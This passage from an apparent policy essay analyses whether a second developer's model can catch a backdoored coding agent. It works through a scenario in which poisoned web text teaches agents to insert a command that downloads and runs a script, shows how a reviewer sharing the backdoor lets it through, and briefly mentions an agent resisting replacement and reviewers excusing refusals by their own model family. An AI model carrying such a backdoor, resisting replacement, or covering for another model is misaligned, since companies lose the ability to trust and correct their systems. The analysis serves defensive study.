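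Having a second model screen training data looks less promising than having it review finished work. Draganov and colleagues told GPT-5.1-mini exactly how their attack on fine-tuning data worked, but it still could not reliably remove the poisoned data. Audits of the trained models sometimes detected the poisoning.

When two models answer the same task, disagreement is usually more informative than agreement. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 2% chance that exactly one of two models has a certain backdoor and a 1% chance that both do. By luck, the tester tries a task that contains the trigger. Two clean models give matching answers 90% of the time, two models with the same backdoor 95% of the time, and a clean model and a backdoored one 5% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the observed result, then rescales them to add up to 100%:

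| | Before the test | If the models agree | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has the backdoor | 97% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| Only one has it | 2% | 0.1% | 16.3% |
| Both have it | 1% | 1.1% | 0.4% |

Agreement between the two models almost rules out a backdoor in only one of them but leaves the chance of a shared backdoor about the same. Disagreement makes a backdoor in one model eight times as likely, so it is worth investigating, even though the cause will be an ordinary mistake five times out of six. If the task doesn't contain the trigger, neither result changes any of these probabilities.

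### A coding agent and its reviewer

Suppose a company's coding agent comes from developer A, and a model from developer B reviews every change before it goes into the company's software, either approving it or holding it for a person. An attacker has put text on the web that teaches models the false claim that software in folders with a certain name needs a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's site. Hu and colleagues planted a similar backdoor in small models. Suppose also that an agent with the backdoor writes the command 90% of the time when the folder name comes up, and a reviewer without the backdoor catches the command 95% of the time.

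If only the agent has the backdoor, 4.5% of the attacker's attempts get past review (0.9 × 0.05), compared with 90% without a reviewer. The first command the reviewer catches also gives the company a good clue to the trigger. If only the reviewer has the backdoor, the agent never writes the command, so the reviewer has nothing to approve.

Now suppose both models have the backdoor but nobody uses the folder name. The agent writes normal code and the reviewer finds normal bugs. After 10,000 changes, the company has a record of sensible reviews that would look the same if neither model had a backdoor. That record is good evidence that the pair handles ordinary bugs well, but the company may trust it too far, perhaps by letting approved changes go live without human review.

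When the attacker does use the folder name, the result depends on what the reviewer has learned from the poisoned data. A backdoor that makes a model write a command may not make it approve one. If the backdoor makes the reviewer produce gibberish, the change is stopped as long as the company's system requires a clear approval. A false fact is more dangerous, because a reviewer that has learned that the folder needs this command may treat it as correct. If such a reviewer catches the command only 10% of the time, 81% of attempts get through. The 10% is a guess, because Hu and colleagues tested agents, not reviewers.

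Comparing code from two agents would help little here, because both would usually write the same command. But a reviewer can work with less information than the agent had. If the company's software replaces folder names with neutral labels before the reviewer reads a change, the reviewer never sees the trigger, and the figure should fall back to about 4.5%. The reviewer loses some context, and the method fails if the trigger is in something it has to read, such as the code itself. Against this attack, a rule that blocks any command to download and run a script would work better, because poisoned training data can't affect it.

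An accidental habit is easier to discover than the backdoor, which gave no warning. Suppose both models have learned from public code to switch off a security check whenever it causes an error, and the agent does this in 500 of 10,000 changes. A reviewer with the same habit might object to only 50 of these and let the other 450 through. But a company that reads the 50 objections will soon learn of the habit and can write a rule against it.

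Review by a second developer's model helps only with habits that show up in everyday work. A tendency to resist being replaced might appear only when the company replaces the agent, so earlier reviews would miss it, as they would miss a backdoor. Reviewers may also excuse conduct that fits their own training, as Claude models did when they judged transcripts of other Claude models refusing instructions.

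### What makes two models differ

A second model can be free of the first model's hidden disposition only if the two differ in whatever caused it. Having different developers is only rough evidence that they do.

The simplest difference between two models is when their training data ends. A model whose crawl ended before a campaign began cannot have learned from that campaign in pretraining. Llama 3.1's pretraining data, for example, are older than most of the Pravda network's articles. A developer can also train a new model on an old crawl, though the model will know less about recent events. But a buyer has to know when the campaign started, which is unlikely for a backdoor that nobody has found. Newer post-training data, or text from newer models, can also reintroduce the poisoned content. An early cut-off hardly helps against common tendencies, because models can learn these from material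 older than the web, such as stories about rebellious machines.

Different filters help when a campaign is small enough to get past one developer's filters but not the other's. Stricter filtering also removes good text, such as the real technical documentation that the DCLM pipeline rejected. Graf and colleagues suggest a more targeted filter that gives less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Few pages have comments, so a developer could drop all of those pages and lose only a small part of its crawl. Attackers with their own websites could still get text into the training data.

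Different post-training helps more against common tendencies than any other difference between two developers' models, and customers get it without paying extra. It helps much less against behavior set off by a rare trigger, which clean post-training seldom affects. Two developers' post-training may also be more similar than it looks if one of them trains on answers from the other's model.

The most thorough approach is to train one of the models on text from somewhere else. Langlais, Rosas Hinostroza and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, describe a collection of about two trillion tokens that the French company Pleias assembled from public-domain and openly licensed sources. It contains no general web crawl, so comments under news articles and pages from propaganda sites have no direct way in. Some of its parts are still open to outsiders:

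| Part of Common Corpus | Tokens (billions) | How an attacker could add text |
|---|---|---|
| Old books and periodicals | 886 | Very difficult |
| Government, legal and financial documents | 407 | Difficult |
| Code | 283 | Upload it to GitHub |
| Scientific papers | 281 | Publish an open-access paper |
| Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, YouTube transcripts and similar | 73 | Edit an article or post a video |
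| Wikidata | 68 | Edit an entry |

For a coding agent, the corpus is less separate from other developers' training data than its contents suggest. Its code comes from The Stack, a public collection of GitHub files that other developers can also use. Langlais and colleagues cleaned that code partly with filters from the project behind StarCoder2, and that project's pipeline let through nearly all of Poison Fountain's code.

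Other companies' models have also affected the corpus. Pleias corrected scanned text with a model built on Meta's Llama 3, which may rewrite badly damaged pages instead of correcting them. The corpus also has no instruction examples for post-training, so anyone who builds an assistant from it must get them elsewhere. Using examples written by a leading company's model would undo some of the separation. Langlais and colleagues also hope to add web archives with permissive licences, which would make the corpus larger but less separate.

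Common Corpus is so heavy in old books that it may contain much less writing about AI than a web crawl. When Tice and colleagues removed such writing from their training data, their models made fewer misaligned choices, so a model trained on Common Corpus might start with better defaults. This is a guess until someone runs the same test on such a model.

### The cost in capability

A model trained on a separate corpus may be too weak to check a leading one. Langlais and colleagues partly concede this, saying that two trillion tokens are suitable for models of limited size but that larger ones will need far more. The publicly documented models they mention trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens. The Pleias models that trained only on Common Corpus had at most 3 billion parameters. By the older rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, two trillion tokens would be enough for a 100-billion-parameter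 model, but developers now often use far more text than that rule suggests.

A reviewer does not have to be as capable as the agent it checks, though. Noticing that a change downloads and runs an unknown script takes much less skill than writing the software around it. Two of Pleias's small models led their size class at answering questions from supplied documents, so training on a separate corpus can produce a useful specialist. The company could keep a second leading model to look for harder faults and add a small, separately trained one to flag suspicious changes.

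The small model should not get a vote, because adding weaker judges to a panel made the majority vote slightly less accurate. The main drawback of using it as an alarm is false warnings. If it wrongly flags 5% of 10,000 changes and a person needs ten minutes to clear each flag, clearing them all takes about 83 hours. A bank might accept that much extra work for its payment software, but few companies would for an internal website.

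This reply does not work for subtle sabotage. If a capable agent hides a fault in a difficult piece of geometry, a model with 3 billion parameters will probably miss it, regardless of its training data.

### What a buyer can find out

A buyer can learn little about most models' data lineage, meaning the sources of their training data and the other models that helped produce it. Public summaries rarely go beyond names such as Common Crawl. In its guidance on AI supply chains, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) suggests asking vendors where they get their training data and how they make sure that nobody has tampered with it. It also recommends requiring an AI bill of materials, a document that lists a system's components and can include its training data sources. Agencies from seven other countries, including the United States and Britain, co-signed the guidance.

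These questions suit a buyer who is assessing one model. If two vendors both name Common Crawl, the buyer learns that their models could have the same poison, but not how likely that is. Someone choosing a pair of models would also want to ask each vendor:

- When did the newest crawl in the pretraining corpus end?
- Does text extraction remove readers' comments?
- Which public code datasets did the developer use, and which versions?
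- Which other companies' models wrote or scored any of the training data?

A government or a large bank might get answers under a confidentiality agreement, but a small firm probably would not.

Technical proof of a dataset's origin does not rule out poisoning. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that a hash can show that nobody has changed a dataset since its publication, but does not cover anything that happened before. A dataset that already contained poisoned pages when it was published will pass the check.

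Publishing everything could also help attackers. Graf and colleagues point out that developers of open models reveal their data sources and filtering tools, which an attacker could use to refine poisoned text, though nobody has established how much this would help. Answering buyers or regulators privately would reveal less to an attacker.

### Official advice on using several suppliers

The Australian guidance also recommends "ensemble methods", which are close to developer diversity. They involve training models on different datasets, or different parts of one dataset, and comparing their results. If a dataset or model has been tampered with, combinations that include it may stand out. The Centre adds that this takes extra resources and may not be practical for lower-risk uses.

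This works for a developer that controls its own datasets. A buyer of two commercial models doesn't know whether their datasets differ in the relevant way, and if both contain the poison, comparing the models won't reveal it. The Centre also warns in its guidance that comparing a model's live results with reference data is invalid if the reference data are also poisoned. The same warning should apply to ensembles, because each model serves as a reference for the others.

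American national-security policy addresses a different problem, which is dependence on a single vendor. Until recently, Anthropic was the only vendor approved for classified military use, and it had a long dispute with the Pentagon, according to The Star's *Trump signs AI memo addressing issues in Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave agencies 120 days to revise their procurement so they could quickly adopt leading models from multiple vendors. The Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies in May, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

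The memorandum is largely about keeping AI available if a vendor withdraws or changes it. Using several vendors would achieve this even if all their models were trained on the same text. The White House does not mention shared training data, and it would be a mistake to treat those eight agreements as protection against a common backdoor. Agencies must also ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade a system the military depends on. A vendor could sign such a clause in good faith without knowing that its model had acquired a backdoor from web data.

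Even with eight suppliers, the military may not have two models working on the same task. Rand Waldron of Oracle, quoted by Defense One (2026), expects it to use different models for jobs such as writing code, managing supply chains and targeting. Dividing the work limits the damage one bad model can do, but leaves no second model to check the same code. Waldron also says officials are asking cloud companies to make their systems easier to connect, which would speed up switching but not make the replacement safer.

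The LessWrong post *AI in Government Resilience in an Era of AI Monoculture* argues that a flaw in shared data or methods might appear in more than one company's model, an argument missing from this policy.

In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned that common AI models and data sources could make firms' trading, lending and pricing move together. A 2026 review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, reported by Insurance Journal (2026), warned of common points of failure if firms rely on the same models, cloud providers or infrastructure. A bank could respond by dividing its work between two developers, which would help if one developer's service failed, but not if poisoned training data had given both models the same hidden disposition.

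The FSB's newer advice to individual firms focuses less on common data. The FSB advises firms to consider supply-chain and concentration risks and to plan how they would leave a supplier, according to Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). But its consultation draft suggests recording a model's training data only if the firm developed the model itself. A bank that followed this could list two AI suppliers without noting that both had trained on the same crawl. The draft also allows for relevant information from suppliers, such as model cards, and a bank could record crawl dates and data sources there.

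The Cyber Risk Institute told the Financial Stability Board that good practice at individual institutions may not be enough to deal with correlated behaviour across the financial system. A bank can ask its two suppliers about their data, but probably only a regulator could find out whether most banks' suppliers have the same weakness.
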